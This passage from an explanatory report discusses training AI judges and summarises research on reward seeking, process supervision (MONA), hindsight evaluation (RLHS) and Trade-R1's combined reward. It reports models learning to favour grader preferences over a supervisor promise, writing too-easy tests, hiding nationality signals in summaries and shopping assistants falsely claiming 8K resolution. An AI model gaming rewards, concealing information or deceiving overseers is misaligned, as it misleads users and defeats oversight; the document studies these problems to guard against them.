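A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. When the grader and the developers agree, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves identically to one that follows the grader's. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the company's leaders preferred honesty. The documents for the other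 copy swapped these preferences.

Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during one training run. The trend was stronger in some tasks than others, and o3 is now an old model.

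A judge trained on audit grades could learn the auditors' preferences in the same way, and the company would not notice as long as the auditors and the board wanted the same things. A developer could check by teaching one copy of the judge that auditors like caution and another that they like growth. If the two copies chose different plans from the same file, the judge would be following the auditors' preferences rather than the evidence.

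### Rewarding merit that people can foresee

Process supervision rewards the steps of a model's work instead of only its result. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off for reasoning problems. Rewards for final answers are reliable if the checker is, but they give no direct information about which steps helped. Models that grade each step give more detailed feedback, but they can be biased and easier to exploit. In experiments from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), rewards based only on outcomes stopped giving a useful signal after a few training steps.

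Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose ignoring later results altogether. After each action, the model receives

reward = immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. Training takes no account of what happens afterwards, so the model gains nothing by preparing a trick that pays off later.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. When trained with MONA, it did not, and its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. A debater that proposes the milestones for its own plan could similarly choose easy ones to get good scores later.

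In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan using only the summary, which was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide signals of nationality in the summary's tone. MONA prevented this, but the signals returned when the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy's decision turned out. So auditors whose grades will train a judge should not know how the plan ended, even if they are immune to outcome bias.

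The drawback of this protection is that a model learns only strategies whose merit the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. An overseer would probably have discouraged the move, since top players took it for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant.

Poor foresight can also make models worse at the intended task. In a simple grid game, models trained with noisy approval did the task less reliably and needed some reward from later steps to perform well. If auditors always underestimate licensing, they will train a judge to underestimate it too, and no result will correct the error. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of that time, because they thought people could probably still detect those systems' cheating.

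An overseer may also judge badly because the model has misled them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *RLHS*) rewarded AI shopping assistants for how satisfied customers were at the end of a conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but the purchases' value to customers fell below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that products had 8K resolution. When evaluators saw a simulated result of the purchase before giving a rating, both satisfaction and value rose. AI models played the customers and evaluators during training, but the assistants trained this way also did better in a study with human participants.

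These results are consistent with the case for MONA, which removes the reward for setting up a later success but not the reward for deceiving the overseer now. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend pairing it with scalable oversight. Debate could provide that oversight, since an opponent can immediately expose a false claim about a television. Hindsight also worked well in the shop because a product either met the customer's requirement or did not, whereas a plant's profit in 2031 depends much more on luck.

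### Combining the three scores

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained a model to pick shares using both results and a check on its reasoning. An AI judge scored whether the evidence supported the reasoning, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the decision fitted the evidence. The average of these scores, s, runs from 0 to 1. If r is the return over the next ten days relative to the market, the reward is

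r × (0.5 + s) for a gain, and r × (2 − s) for a loss.

| Result | Well reasoned (s = 0.9) | Poorly reasoned (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 4% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Loss of 4% | −4.4 | −7.6 |

The method reduces the influence of luck without removing it, because it still rewards a lucky gain with poor reasoning and penalizes an unlucky loss with good reasoning. It also makes gains noisier when the reasoning is good. At s = 1, it multiplies a gain by 1.5 and therefore the variance due to luck by 2.25. Sun and colleagues report less exploitation of the reward and better performance when they moved the model from Chinese to American shares. Their test covered only four months, and a well-documented mistake could pass their check because it measures consistency.

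The tournament provides some evidence on combining scores for people. The group's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.330 when scored on process alone, 0.297 when scored on both process and accuracy, and 0.277 when scored on accuracy alone. Comments were more persuasive under the combined scoring than under accuracy alone. A company that already audits its judge would therefore probably gain by scoring the judge's forecasts too.

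The manufacturer could combine grades and results by treating them as separate evidence of soundness. Suppose half of all plans are sound, and auditors give good grades to 75% of the sound ones and 35% of the unsound ones. With the success rates used before, a plan that gets a good grade has a 79% chance of being sound if it succeeds and a 52% chance if it fails. For a plan that gets a bad grade, the chances are 40% and 16%. The auditors would have to grade without knowing the result, or the calculation would count it twice. The manufacturer would also have to assume the auditors' error rates, because nobody can observe soundness directly.

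The company could give the judge the auditors' specific findings within weeks, such as a demand study the judge failed to question. As forecasts come due, the company could also correct the judge's probabilities. For example, if events the judge gives an 80% chance happen only 65% of the time, the judge should lower such forecasts. The company could keep the plans' final results out of training and use them only to check the auditors' grades.

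Manchuliantsau suggests a similar rule for RouteCast. Results never change an old forecast, and a new version of the scorer replaces the old one only if it does better on finished cases that its developers held back.

None of these studies combined all three scores or trained a judge on debates over plans. If one year's results provide only as much information as about 14 independent results, the company would need many years of debates to tell whether training the judge to earn good audit grades was worthwhile.
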